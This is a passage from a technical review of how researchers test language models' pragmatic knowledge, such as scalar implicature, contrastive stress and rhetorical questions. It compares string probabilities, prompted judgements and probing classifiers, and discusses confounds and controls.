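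In all four Llama 3.2 models that Pan and Kehler tested, the description lowered the probability of the continuation more after verbs like "detests" than after verbs like "babysits". GPT-2 did not show this pattern. The continuation is identical in every version, so its length, wording and negation can't explain the result, and neither the verb nor the description explains it alone. A learned association between particular verbs and descriptions could still explain it, though Pan and Kehler consider that unlikely. The result is some of the better evidence that string probabilities can reflect an unstated inference, but the inference is about causes and doesn't involve a scale of weaker and stronger words.

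Cho and Kim (2024), in *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs*, used a similar design for "some". They scored the same "some" sentence after a question containing "all" and after one containing "any", reasoning that only the "all" question calls for the implicature. But a question with "all" may also raise the probability the model assigns to "all" in the answer, and that alone could lower the score for "some".

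### Expectations about unspoken alternatives

In their 2023 work on unspoken alternatives, Hu and colleagues used string probability to estimate what human listeners expect. Mary's listener can reject "excellent" only if it comes to mind as something she might have said. The researchers estimated how readily it does by measuring the surprisal of "excellent" after "The movie is good, but not …". The lower the surprisal, the more often people should reject "excellent" when they hear "good".

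The frame states the implicature, but the model assigns a probability to "excellent" only after the speaker has begun a contrast with "but not". Speakers' general reluctance to spell out the inference should therefore matter much less here than in the comparison of two whole sentences.

The analysis within a single scale used 1,363 sentences containing "some" from recorded telephone conversations. People had rated how similar each sentence was in meaning to a version with "some, but not all". The surprisal of "all", measured with BERT, correlated with these ratings at −0.400, so people tended to understand "not all" more strongly when "all" was more expected in the sentence.

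The same measure did poorly across scales. Using GPT-2 and four sets of human data covering 148 word pairs, the researchers found a reliable correlation in only one set (−0.361). Competition between wordings was again the problem. After "The elephant is big, but not", GPT-2 gave the highest probability to "huge", while the researchers who ran the human experiment had asked people about "enormous".

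The researchers therefore built a second measure that counts alternatives by meaning. For each pair, they took up to 1,000 words of the same part of speech and averaged their probabilities, giving more weight to words closer in meaning to the tested one. If a stands for a candidate word and sim for its similarity to the strong word, the measure is

−log [Σ P(a) · sim(a, strong) / Σ sim(a, strong)].

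This measure correlated reliably with human rates in three of the four sets, with correlations between −0.342 and −0.415. It did not in the data from van Tiel and colleagues (−0.167), which had the fewest participants and word pairs. For the telephone sentences, a similar measure built from eight quantifiers had a correlation of −0.432. It also improved on predictions from the grammatical and contextual features that an earlier study had identified, whereas the surprisal of "all" did not.

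A correlation of −0.4 accounts for about 16% of the variance, which leaves much of scalar diversity unexplained. Some human "Yes" answers may not involve alternatives. For example, people told that a movie started at 2:30 will conclude that it didn't finish at 2:30, but only because they know how long movies last.

The study also doesn't test whether BERT or GPT-2 draws implicatures. Drawing one requires finding the alternative and then rejecting it, and these results mainly concern the first step. A model may assign a high probability to "excellent" after "good, but not" simply because the phrase is common, and still treat "The movie is good" as compatible with an excellent movie.

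### Choosing a model and a format

String probability is easiest to interpret in a base model. Turning a base model into a chat model involves rewarding good replies, which can change the probabilities of ordinary sentences. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that this is one reason GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did better when it generated answers than when they scored its probabilities. The change isn't always a serious problem, since Pan and Kehler found their effect in both the base and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2.

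Chat models also take input in a template, with markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual knowledge, places the markers as if the model had generated the answer itself, which makes sense for scoring a reply to a question. But if "The movie is good" is in the user's turn and "The movie is not excellent" is in the assistant's, the score reflects how likely an assistant is to reply to the first sentence with the second. Both sentences need to be in the same turn, or in plain text without a template.

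Small details of the text can also affect the score. In many vocabularies, "excellent" with a space before it is a different token from "excellent" without one, so if the space between the anchor and the candidate is missing, the model is scoring a typing error. Researchers can check for such problems by repeating the analysis with different formats and scoring formulas. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six Norwegian base models under two setups that differed in several ways, including how they presented the options and corrected for length. The setups ranked the models in largely opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.6.

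## What happens when prompts and string probabilities are tried on the same items

Hu and Levy tested whether prompted judgements and string probabilities measure an ability equally well by applying both to the same items. If they did, researchers could use whichever was more convenient. Later researchers have reused much of this design. None of Hu and Levy's tasks tested implicature, but their results show how much the two measurements can disagree even when the right answer is clear.

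### Word prediction, plausibility and grammar

Hu and Levy used four tasks. The first was to predict the last word of a sentence, such as "wings" in "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large wings." They took 384 sentences from an existing collection and, because the models might have seen those in training, added 222 items from news articles published in March 2023. The second task was to choose the more plausible of two last words, such as "arrow" over "interview" for something an archer released. The other two tasks used 735 minimal pairs for grammar, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". In one, they gave the model a single sentence and asked whether it was a good sentence of English. In the other, they gave it both sentences and asked which was better.

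Each task compared string probability with three types of prompt, each further from plain word prediction than the last. The first asks a question and then gives the test sentence, so in word prediction the model continues the sentence directly. The second keeps this order but phrases the request as an instruction to "a helpful writing assistant". The third gives the sentence first, so the question comes between it and the model's answer. The six models were three sizes of Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series.

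String probability gave the best score in nearly every comparison. The exceptions included the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted words best when given an instruction, and two of the OpenAI models, which did relatively well on plausibility with the most complex prompt.

String probability's advantage on grammar comes partly from how the tests work. String probability always compares the two sentences of a pair. With the single-sentence prompt, the model answers "Yes" or "No" to each sentence separately, and its score is the average of how often it accepts grammatical sentences and how often it rejects ungrammatical ones. A model that answers "Yes" to everything scores 50%, even if it always gives "Yes" a higher probability for the grammatical sentence. Such a model is sensitive to grammaticality, but its criterion for answering "Yes" is too lenient. When the prompt contained both sentences,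 accuracy rose for every model that had scored above chance.

Hu and Levy also checked whether the methods agreed item by item. For most tasks, they took the difference in log probability between the right and wrong option under each method, then correlated the two sets of differences. For word prediction, they used the log probability of the actual last word. These are the correlations, averaged over models and datasets:

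| Task | Simple question | Instruction | Complex question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Choice between two words | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Judging one sentence | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Choice between two sentences | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The task matters more than the wording of the prompt, which makes almost no difference for grammar. Results also vary widely between models, which the averages don't show. When models chose between two sentences in response to the simple question, the correlation was −0.32 for the smallest Flan-T5 and zero for the weakest OpenAI model, but between 0.41 and 0.45 for the other four.

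The expected correlation is obvious only for word prediction. There, the prompted model has to say which word is most likely to come next, so a model that answered perfectly would reproduce its own next-word probabilities. For grammar, two methods could both pick the right sentence every time and still be uncorrelated, because the size of a difference in string probability depends on things like how rare the wrong verb form is. A low correlation therefore shows that the methods respond to different features of the items, but doesn't show that either is wrong.

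### Later tests on plausibility and manner

Hu and Levy's plausibility prompts asked which word was more likely to come next, whereas Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, asked about plausibility directly. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models (Mistral, Falcon and MPT). The plausible sentence had the higher string probability in 71% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset, but Falcon and MPT performed at chance with every prompt.

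In Mistral, however, instruction tuning reversed the gap between string probability and one type of prompt. On the hardest pairs, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", the base version scored 82% with string probability and 63% when it had to choose between two numbered sentences. In the instruction-tuned version, which is the same size, string probability fell to 73% and the forced choice rose to 84%. The reversal occurred only with this type of prompt. When Kauf and colleagues showed the tuned model one sentence at a time and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right, it scored 46%, where guessing would score 25%.

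Cong (2024), in *Manner implicatures in large language models*, used both methods to study a true implicature, but not on the same items. A manner implicature arises when a speaker chooses a roundabout wording. "I had the ability to fix it" suggests that the speaker didn't fix it, while "I was able to fix it" suggests that they did. Cong measured string probability for sentences like these in seven models, but prompted two other models with sentences like "I'm not unaware of it", so the study can't show which method gives more favourable results.

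String comparisons can be misleading for implicatures. Cong computed which interpretation was less surprising after each version of a sentence. On the 123 pairs about ability, six of the seven models always favoured "I could have fixed it (and I did)", whichever version came before it. Their accuracy was therefore exactly 50%, the same as guessing would give, although they had a fixed preference for one interpretation.

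### Scalar implicature under both methods

Cho applied Hu and Levy's design to scalar implicature, using the same items for prompts and string probabilities. The items are based on the 60 word pairs from Ronai and Xiang's experiment. GPT-4o wrote 100 sentences for each weaker word, which gave 6,000 sets of three sentences. Each set contains an original such as "The movie is good", a candidate that denies the stronger word, and a candidate that asserts it. Cho tested Flan-T5 Small, Base and Large, and Qwen2 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

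Each method produces one verdict per item. For string probability, the verdict was the candidate with the higher probability after Mary's sentence. In the yes/no test, Cho asked about each candidate separately and counted the verdict as pragmatic if the model gave "Yes" a higher probability for the "not excellent" candidate than for the other. In the forced choice, the prompt numbered the candidates 1 and 2, and the verdict was the candidate whose number was more probable. "Accuracy" in the study is the share of pragmatic verdicts.

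String probability was less accurate than prompting for nearly all models in both tests. The exceptions were the smaller Flan-T5 models in the yes/no test, where string probability slightly outperformed some of the prompts. Qwen2 was the most extreme case, with very low accuracy using string probability but close to 100% in several forced-choice conditions.

Yet Cho concludes that neither method is consistently better. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracy results, which favour prompts about as clearly as Hu and Levy's favour string probability. The conclusion makes more sense if it refers to how much the verdicts vary between word pairs. By that measure, string probability did better for Flan-T5 Small in the yes/no test, and prompts did better for the larger Flan-T5 models.

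Ronai and Xiang's participants drew the inference only 38.71% of the time on average across the same 60 pairs, so higher accuracy isn't more human-like here.

In the string comparison, the extra "not" in the pragmatic candidate lowers its score, and Cho did not use a baseline to correct for this. The uncorrected penalty could easily explain Qwen2's low scores. Flan-T5's scores are harder to interpret because it isn't an ordinary left-to-right model. Hu and Levy scored its sentences by hiding one word at a time and adding up the log probabilities of the hidden words. If Cho did the same, the string scores for the two model families measure different quantities.

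In the forced-choice prompts that Cho prints, the pragmatic candidate is always option 1, and the verdict is the log probability of "1" minus that of "2". Hu and Levy ran their forced choices in both orders and averaged the results, but Cho describes no such step. A model that always gives "1" the higher probability would therefore get a perfect score regardless of the candidates' content.

The Qwen2 results look very much like this. In eight of the nine combinations of Qwen2 model and forced-choice prompt, accuracy was the same, or almost the same, for all 60 word pairs. In the ninth, the 7-billion-parameter model with the instruction prompt, accuracy varied widely between pairs. The instruction differs from the simple question only in a few words of framing. If the model gave uniform verdicts because of how it understood "good" and the other weak words, this small change should not have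 mattered so much.

Another possible explanation is that the model picks "The movie is not excellent" by elimination. Neither option expresses the literal reading, and "The movie is excellent" doesn't follow from "The movie is good". Swapping the order of the options would remove the effect of position, but the model could still answer by elimination.

The yes/no test is more robust because it compares the probability of "Yes" for the two candidates, so a constant bias towards "Yes" cancels out. But a literal reader should answer "No" to both, and the result then depends on which candidate gets a slightly higher probability of "Yes".

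**Variation between word pairs.** People draw the scalar inference for some word pairs and not for others, a pattern called scalar diversity. To test whether the models reproduced it, Cho arranged the 60 word pairs in order, plotted the accuracy for each and calculated the slope. A steep downward slope is meant to show that the model varies between pairs as people do. With string probability, the slopes ranged from −1.17 to −1.90 in Flan-T5 and were about −0.3 in Qwen2. With prompts, they ranged from zero to −2.37.

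These numbers mean different things depending on how the pairs were ordered. Cho writes that the pairs are arranged "according to their tendency to trigger pragmatic interpretations", which could refer to the human rates or to each model's own verdicts. If it refers to the model's own verdicts, the slope must be negative, because even random scores slope downwards when sorted from highest to lowest.

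The slopes suggest that the pairs were ordered by the model's own verdicts. None of the slopes is positive, and seven are steeper than −2.2. If the unit is percentage points per word pair, the steepest slope possible with 60 pairs is about −2.5, which requires 100% accuracy on the first 30 pairs and 0% on the rest. If the pairs were in human order, Flan-T5 Large could reach −2.37 only by agreeing almost perfectly with people about which pairs yield the inference. That would be very surprising for a model with 780 million parameters, and Cho doesn't mention it.

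The slopes for Flan-T5 Large are also steep under both methods in the forced-choice test, yet its scores from the two methods are almost uncorrelated. The scores would normally correlate if both curves fell across the word pairs in the same order. The slopes probably show how much a model's scores vary between word pairs, not whether they vary as people's judgments do.

Cho finds only weak correlations between the two methods. None is higher than 0.27, and several for Flan-T5 Large and Qwen2 are near zero or negative. Cho describes the correlations in one place as comparing preference scores across items, and in another as comparing accuracy. The first description is more likely to be right, because Qwen2's forced-choice accuracy hardly varies in most conditions, and a score that doesn't vary can't correlate with anything.

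By itself, that resembles Hu and Levy's averages for grammar. But both studies tested Flan-T5 Large with the same three types of prompt, so its results can be compared more closely. When the model had to choose the more grammatical of two sentences, its prompted answers had correlations with string probability of between 0.45 and 0.49. When it had to choose between the two candidates for a scalar implicature, the correlations were all within 0.04 of zero. A fixed order of options is unlikely to explain this, since a constant lean towards "1" adds roughly the same amount to every item and leaves the correlation unchanged. For this model at least, the two methods agree much less on scalar implicature than on grammar.

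### When forced choice does better

Pasternak compared the methods on which word in a sentence carries the stress, a phenomenon closer to pragmatics than subject-verb agreement is. If someone asks, "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer, while "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Both sentences are fine on their own, and only the question makes one better than the other. With "only", the stress can affect whether a sentence is true. Suppose a pub serves food and drinks at the bar, and serves drinks nowhere else. Then it's true that the pub "only serves drinks at the BAR", but false that it "only serves DRINKS at the bar".

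The 282 minimal pairs include 52 with "only" and 50 with a question and answer. The rest involve "too", adverbs such as "usually", and contrasts such as "Sarah didn't buy the GREEN shirt." The pairs require a model to fit a sentence to its context, but not to work out something the speaker left unsaid, so they don't test pragmatic inference as such. But they suit string probability much better than Cho's items do, because the two sentences of a pair contain the same words in the same order, with no extra "not" in either.

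Written text has no audible stress, so Pasternak marked it in eight common ways, including capitals, underlining, and the HTML and Markdown codes for bold and italics. He tested 17 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with between 600 million and 35 billion parameters. To measure string probability, he put the context in the user's turn and the test sentence in the assistant's reply. In the pairs with "too" and in some of the contrasts, the sentence continued a reply that had already begun. For prompting, he used two versions of a forced choice and two of a yes/no question about whether a sentence was acceptable in the context. He presented every forced choice in both orders.

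String probability scored above chance in all 17 models. In the smaller models it was more accurate than prompting, as in earlier studies. Prompting was more accurate in larger models, and the forced choice generally did better than the yes/no question. As a check, Pasternak removed the context and ran everything again. The larger models still scored slightly above chance, so some answers could be guessed from the sentences alone, but the scores with context were far higher.

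In some of the larger models, forced choice significantly outperformed string probability. This happened in five of the 34 combinations of model and forced-choice prompt, one with Qwen3.5 27B and four with Gemma 4, where the gap was wide. The best result overall was 95.3%, from a forced choice with Gemma 4 31B.

Pasternak suggests that string probability suffers because these models seldom put bold tags around a word to mark stress unless someone else in the conversation has done so. Both sentences in a pair are therefore improbable as replies, which makes the effect of stressing the right word harder to detect. In a forced choice, the odd formatting is part of the input, so it doesn't matter whether the model would have produced it. The model also sees the two sentences side by side, which makes the question clearer. The yes/no question also puts the formatting in the input, but it doesn't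 show the sentences side by side. Since it did poorly, the side-by-side comparison may matter more, although better wording might have helped the yes/no question too.

If this explanation is right, even stranger formatting should hurt string probability more than forced choice. To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual markers with ten random ones, each with three to five symbols before the stressed word and the same symbols in reverse after it. Accuracy fell overall, but string probability was still better than chance in every model, so the models had learned something more general than the meaning of capitals or italics. Forced choice lost less accuracy than string probability in nearly every model, and it was significantly better in twelve combinations, up from five.

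String probability often started from a higher score, so it had more room to drop. But forced choice still dropped less in four of the five combinations where it started ahead. It also did better in a regression that controlled for original accuracy. The prediction is specific, and the result supports it well. But all 17 models were instruction-tuned, and tuning shapes the style of a model's replies. It would be useful to know whether base models, which have seen plenty of oddly formatted web text, show the same weakness.

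### Production and comprehension

Pasternak suggests that neither method is the true measure of what a model knows about language. A language model interprets input and generates output, and it may not use the same knowledge for both. He likens string probability to a test of production and prompting to a test of comprehension. On this view, prompted judgements remain informative even if Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) are right that they don't draw on the knowledge behind the model's own string probabilities.

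The idea is appealing for implicature because listeners are the ones who draw implicatures. If Pasternak is right, a good prompted test is closer to the experiments with people than string probability is.

The string measure also involves comprehension, because a model has to use the preceding question to give a higher probability to "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR". The experiments don't show that models have two separate stores of knowledge. The results would look much the same if a model had a single body of knowledge about stress, and unusual formatting merely added noise to its string probabilities.

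### Why the gap changes direction

Model size explains part of the pattern. On grammar, plausibility and stress, small models usually do better with string probability, which fits well with Hu and Frank's account of task demands. But size alone doesn't predict which method does better. With ordinary markers, forced choice beat string probability in Gemma 4 12B but not in the much larger Qwen3 32B. Instruction tuning reversed the gap in Mistral without changing its size. *Probability versus Prompting*, which tested politeness forms that must match across a sentence in Hindi and Korean, reports a clear advantage for string probability across models of different sizes.

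Results also depend on how natural the test strings are to the model. Hu and Levy found an early example in a small Mandarin trial in which GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) chose between two sentences. It scored about 0.6 with string probability and about 0.8 with each of the prompts, the reverse of the English result. They suggest that a model developed mainly for English may be poor at scoring a Chinese sentence with nothing before it, and that the prompts helped by supplying more Chinese text. As with Pasternak's random symbols, the model could judge sentences that it was poorly equipped to produce.

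Scalar implicature doesn't fit either pattern well. "The movie is not excellent" is an ordinary English sentence, and the models Cho tested are small, with at most 7 billion parameters. Small models usually struggle with prompts, so the results for grammar and plausibility suggest that string probability should have done better. Instead, the prompts produced far more pragmatic verdicts. Either the prompts overstate how often these models draw the inference, or string probability understates it, and Cho's design makes both errors likely.

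Running every forced choice in both orders and applying baseline correction to the string scores would help to tell these apart. If Qwen2 turned out to choose option 1 in either order, its near-perfect scores would fall to about 50%. Baseline correction might also raise its string scores, and the gap that Cho found could then shrink or even reverse.

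## Reading pragmatic information from hidden states

A probe works directly on hidden states, so it doesn't require the model to produce an answer, as a prompt does, or depend on how natural a scored sentence is, as a string probability does. Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls the basic idea simple. A researcher trains a classifier to predict a linguistic property from the vectors a model computes, without changing the model. Working out what a successful probe has found is much harder.

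### Training a probe

The researcher first needs labeled items. For grammar, the correct labels are already established, but for implicature the researcher has to decide how to assign them. They could come from experiments with people, so that sentences with "cheap" get a 1 (everyone in van Tiel and colleagues' study inferred "not free") and sentences with "tired" get a 0. Or the researcher could use "The movie is good" in every item and vary what comes before it. The label might then be 1 if Mary has watched the whole movie and 0 if she has seen ten minutes of it.

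Researchers next choose a layer and a token. In a left-to-right model, the hidden state at "movie" can't reflect the later word "good", so they usually take the last token, which is often the full stop. Some average over all the tokens instead. The position can matter a great deal. In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found that probe scores tracked models' answers when the hidden states came from the answer, but not when they came from the sentence being judged.

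The researcher then runs the model on every item, saves the vector h at the chosen place, and fits a logistic classifier to part of the data:

P(label = 1 | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

The product w · h is the sum of the numbers in the vector, each multiplied by its weight. In a made-up example with h = (2, −1), w = (0.8, 0.3) and b = −0.5, w · h + b is 0.8 and the probability is 0.69. Real vectors have a thousand numbers or more.

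Fitting means finding the weights that make the labels of the training items most probable, without letting the weights grow too large. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which uses probes to study grammar, minimises

−(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + α‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is the label of item i and pᵢ the probability the probe gives to label 1. The first part penalises confident mistakes and the second penalises large weights. The researcher sets α using a separate group of development items.

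Finally, the researcher tests the probe on items it has not seen. The result may be an accuracy or an AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen item with label 1 scores higher than a randomly chosen item with label 0, so chance is 0.5. A researcher who tries every layer should pick the best one on the development items, because the highest of, say, thirty test scores will be partly luck.

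**Difference of means** is a simpler way to get the weights. The researcher averages the vectors for each label and subtracts:

w = μ₁ − μ₀.

An item's score is again w · h, and the threshold can be the halfway point between the two averages. This method needs no fitting, which helps when there are few items, but it ignores how much the vectors vary within each group. If the groups differ by 3 units along a very noisy dimension and by 1 unit along one with little noise, difference of means gives the noisy dimension three times the weight. A logistic probe can learn to rely on the less noisy one.

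Logistic probes and difference of means sometimes give nearly the same result. In *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, Florian Braun (2026) probed a Japanese model with 1.5 billion parameters for four pragmatic features, using 56 items for each. For politeness level, the logistic probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two labels) of 0.959, and difference of means reached 0.947. But for indirect refusals, the scores were 0.953 and 0.853. A randomly chosen direction scored 0.641 on politeness, which suggests that a meaningless probe can score well above 0.5 with so few items.

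### What else could produce a high score

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on sentences like "The movie is not excellent", labelled pragmatic, and "The movie is excellent", labelled literal. The probe will probably score close to 100% on new pairs about restaurants or books, because only the pragmatic sentences contain "not". The researcher then applies it to "The movie is good". If the probe returns "literal", the reason may be that the sentence has no negation rather than that the model failed to represent the implicature. A result of "pragmatic" would be no more informative, since "good" and "not excellent" are both fainter praise than "excellent", and their vectors might be similar for that reason alone. Cho's comparison of vector directions involves no trained probe, but it uses the same three sentences, so it has this second problem too.

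A bag-of-words baseline, a classifier that receives only an unordered list of the words in each sentence, reveals the problem with "not". It would also score 100% on these pairs, so the probe's score would not show that the hidden states hold anything more than the word list. *Structured but Silent* (2026) made this comparison for a task outside pragmatics, predicting which capabilities a user's request calls for. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B got 94.0% of requests fully right, and bag-of-words got 83.3%. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe fell to 60.5% and bag-of-words to 38.6%. The hidden states held information that the word list did not, but the probe's original score depended a good deal on surface cues.

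A label based on human rates applies to a whole word pair, so all 100 of Cho's sentences with "good" would carry the same label. If the researcher splits the sentences at random, "good" will appear in both the training and test sets, and the probe can succeed by recognising the word or its usual topics. To prevent this, the researcher has to hold out entire word pairs. Cho's data would then provide only 60 independent labels, very few for a classifier with a thousand or more weights.

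Topic can also mislead a probe, even when no single word reveals the label. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates the general problem with artificial data. When the vectors did not contain the concept, the probe scored about 50%, as expected, but its score rose once the concept's labels correlated with a feature the vectors did contain. Task format can be such a feature, as the title of *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) indicates. The usual check is to test the probe on a new dataset, collected differently, where the accidental correlation is unlikely to hold.

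A probe can also learn the task by itself. With enough training data, a flexible classifier could memorise which words go with which labels, using the hidden states merely to identify the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for part-of-speech tagging. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared, so that a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them. They then subtracted accuracy on this control task from accuracy on the real one and called the difference selectivity:

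| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes were equally accurate on real tags, but the network was far better at memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. In ELMo, the model they studied, the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

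Control tasks suit properties of single words, but Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Researchers have to decide which shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position in probes that predict whether a hidden state copied from a model's written reasoning will help it recover the right answer. Early positions help more often, so the control task gives each position a random label. A scalar implicature study could give each weak word a random label, one for "good" and another for "tired". If the probe did as well on those labels as on the human ones, it would probably just be recognising the words.

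A simpler control is to shuffle the labels among the items, so that there is nothing consistent to learn. The score on test items then shows the chance level for this number of items, dimensions and layers. That level may be well above 50% if the researcher reports only the best layer.

Even with good labels, training and test items may share too much wording. If every fully informed speaker "has watched the whole movie", the probe can succeed just by recognising that phrase. The researcher should write each condition in several ways and test on wordings absent from the training data. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, used this approach with probes for what the sender of a message wants. A deliberately leaky version scored 1.00 at every layer tested, including early ones.

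A perfect probe score in an early layer often means that the probe is detecting something other than the pragmatic feature, because the model has done little processing by then. In Florian Braun's study, the probe for indirect refusals scored 1.000 at the first layer when it read the end of the reply, because polite and blunt replies use different words. A more careful test used the hidden state before the reply, and the probe still scored 0.953. Braun attributes that score to a flaw in the items, since the two kinds of scenario differed in more than the pragmatic feature.

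He reached this conclusion partly because the model's preferred reply changed with the scenario on only 43% of items, compared with 93% for politeness. These figures need some caution, because the study also reports that the model preferred the correct reply on 55% of politeness items in one scenario and 34% in the other. If all three numbers came from the same scores, the preference could have changed on at most 89% of politeness items. The accuracies may come from scores that weren't corrected for length. The diagnosis of the refusal items is still plausible, because it is based on how the scenarios were written.

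### Early work on "some, but not all"

Researchers used sentence vectors to predict how strongly people draw a scalar inference before large chat models existed. *Harnessing the linguistic signal to predict scalar inferences* (Schuster, Chen and Degen, 2019) used the same telephone sentences with "some" and the same human ratings that Hu and colleagues later analysed. The ratings are on a seven-point scale, where higher means a stronger "not all" inference. "Some kids are really having it" averaged 5.9, and "That would take some planning" averaged 1.4.

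Schuster and colleagues fed word vectors from BERT into a second neural network and trained it on 954 sentences to predict the human ratings. On the other 408 sentences, its predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the average ratings. To see what the network had learned, they wrote 25 sentences in 32 versions each. Like the human ratings, its predictions showed a stronger inference for "some of the farmers" than for "some farmers", and for "some" in the subject of a sentence than elsewhere.

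Giving the network the ten preceding utterances did not improve its predictions, although people do use this context. When Schuster and colleagues collected new ratings without it, the ratings correlated at only 0.68 with the original ones, and more of them fell near the middle of the scale. The network therefore predicted pragmatic judgements quite well from cues within the sentence but missed some of the information listeners use.

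This is direct evidence about scalar implicature, but weak evidence about whether BERT draws the inference. The second network had many weights of its own and learned from human ratings, so it may have learned the connection between "of the" and "not all" itself. Schuster and colleagues were testing whether a network could learn to predict the ratings, and a powerful classifier is fine for that purpose.

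### Rhetorical questions and the limits of transfer

The later study *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) examines what transfer to a new dataset can establish. Someone who asks "Who would ever agree with this?" is usually criticising rather than asking for a name. Recognising this is a pragmatic inference, though it involves no scale of weaker and stronger words.

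Yao and colleagues used two existing datasets in which people had labelled questions as rhetorical or informational. The Twitter dataset has 4,997 questions, 2,332 of them rhetorical, each shown with the tweet before it. The Reddit dataset has 971 questions, 609 of them rhetorical, each shown within its paragraph. The main analysis covers Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, with three smaller models as a check. To reduce noise, the researchers compressed each hidden state to the 64 dimensions along which the hidden states varied most. They then compared difference of means with two trained linear probes, a logistic one and a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between the groups.

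Within each dataset, all the probes worked. At the last token, the trained probes reached an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.9 on Twitter and 0.8 to 0.85 on Reddit, and difference of means reached about 0.8 in the deeper layers. Averaging over all tokens did not help and made the Reddit results less stable. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other still had an AUROC of around 0.7 to 0.8.

Probes trained on different datasets do not seem to find a single shared direction for "rhetorical". Yao and colleagues scored the same questions with a probe from each dataset and compared the rankings. In the deeper layers, the rank correlation for the trained probes was often 0.5 or lower. For the 20% of questions that each probe ranked as most rhetorical, the overlap was often below 0.2 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of questions on both lists by the number on either. A value of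 0.2 means that the lists share about a third of their questions, while two random lists would share a fifth (an index of 0.11). The probes agreed somewhat better about the least rhetorical questions, with an overlap of 0.3 to 0.4.

The two directions also ranked different kinds of questions highest. At layer 48 of Qwen3-32B, the top questions for the Reddit direction tended to organise a long argument. Its top-ranked text was a passage on human self-importance built around questions such as "Who but us cares?" The top questions for the Twitter direction tended to be short and punchy. Its top-ranked text, which the Reddit direction ranked 230th, was a paragraph of legal advice that ends with a joke about drinking. Annotators had labelled its second-ranked text, a comment about a request for visitation rights, as informational, so the Twitter direction was probably responding to the form of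 the questions.

The top 1% of Reddit items averaged 189 tokens when ranked by the Reddit direction and 126 when ranked by the Twitter direction. Yao and colleagues take this as a rough sign that the Reddit direction captures more of the surrounding argument. But the average Reddit item has only 58.5 tokens, so both directions tend to rank long passages highly, and the probes may be partly detecting length.

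An invented example shows how a probe can transfer between datasets even when the probes trained on each rely mostly on different features. Suppose the hidden states have one dimension for extended argument and another for short expressions of disbelief, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. On Reddit, rhetorical questions score 2 units higher than informational ones on argument and 0.5 higher on disbelief. On Twitter, the two differences are swapped. The difference-of-means direction is then (2, 0.5) for Reddit and (0.5, 2) for Twitter. On Reddit questions, the Reddit direction has an AUROC of 0.93, and the Twitter direction has 0.75 because rhetorical questions on Reddit also score slightly higher on disbelief. A researcher who saw only the 0.75 might think that both probes had detected a general rhetorical feature.

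Researchers can compare directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It is 0.47 in this example, and Yao and colleagues found values of about 0.2 to 0.4 between datasets. Low similarity alone is weak evidence that two directions differ in practice, and comparing how they rank items is more informative. Directions that differ mainly in dimensions along which the vectors hardly vary will still rank items in much the same way.

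Some of the disagreement between the rankings is probably noise, since the Reddit probes had only 384 training items. Probes trained on two halves of the same dataset would also disagree somewhat, and measuring that disagreement would give a useful baseline. But noise is unlikely to explain everything, because the methods also disagreed within a dataset. The top-ranked questions from difference of means and from the trained probes overlapped by only about 0.25, while the two trained probes ranked the questions almost identically. Different methods can evidently pick out different aspects of the same labels.

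The same could happen with implicature. A probe trained on "some" and "all" might work reasonably well on "good" and "excellent" because "some" and "good" are both vague, or because both tend to occur in cautious statements. To show that scalar implicatures share a representation, a researcher would also need to show that probes trained on different word pairs rank new items similarly, preferably in the order predicted by how often people draw each implicature.

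### Decodable information and used information

As Belinkov explains, a probe can show that hidden states correlate with a property, but not that the model uses the property to make its predictions. This is true even of a probe that passes all these tests, because the researcher trains it after the model is finished and nothing it learns goes back into the model. A hidden state at "good" might contain enough information to predict that Mary means "not excellent", while the later layers don't use that information.

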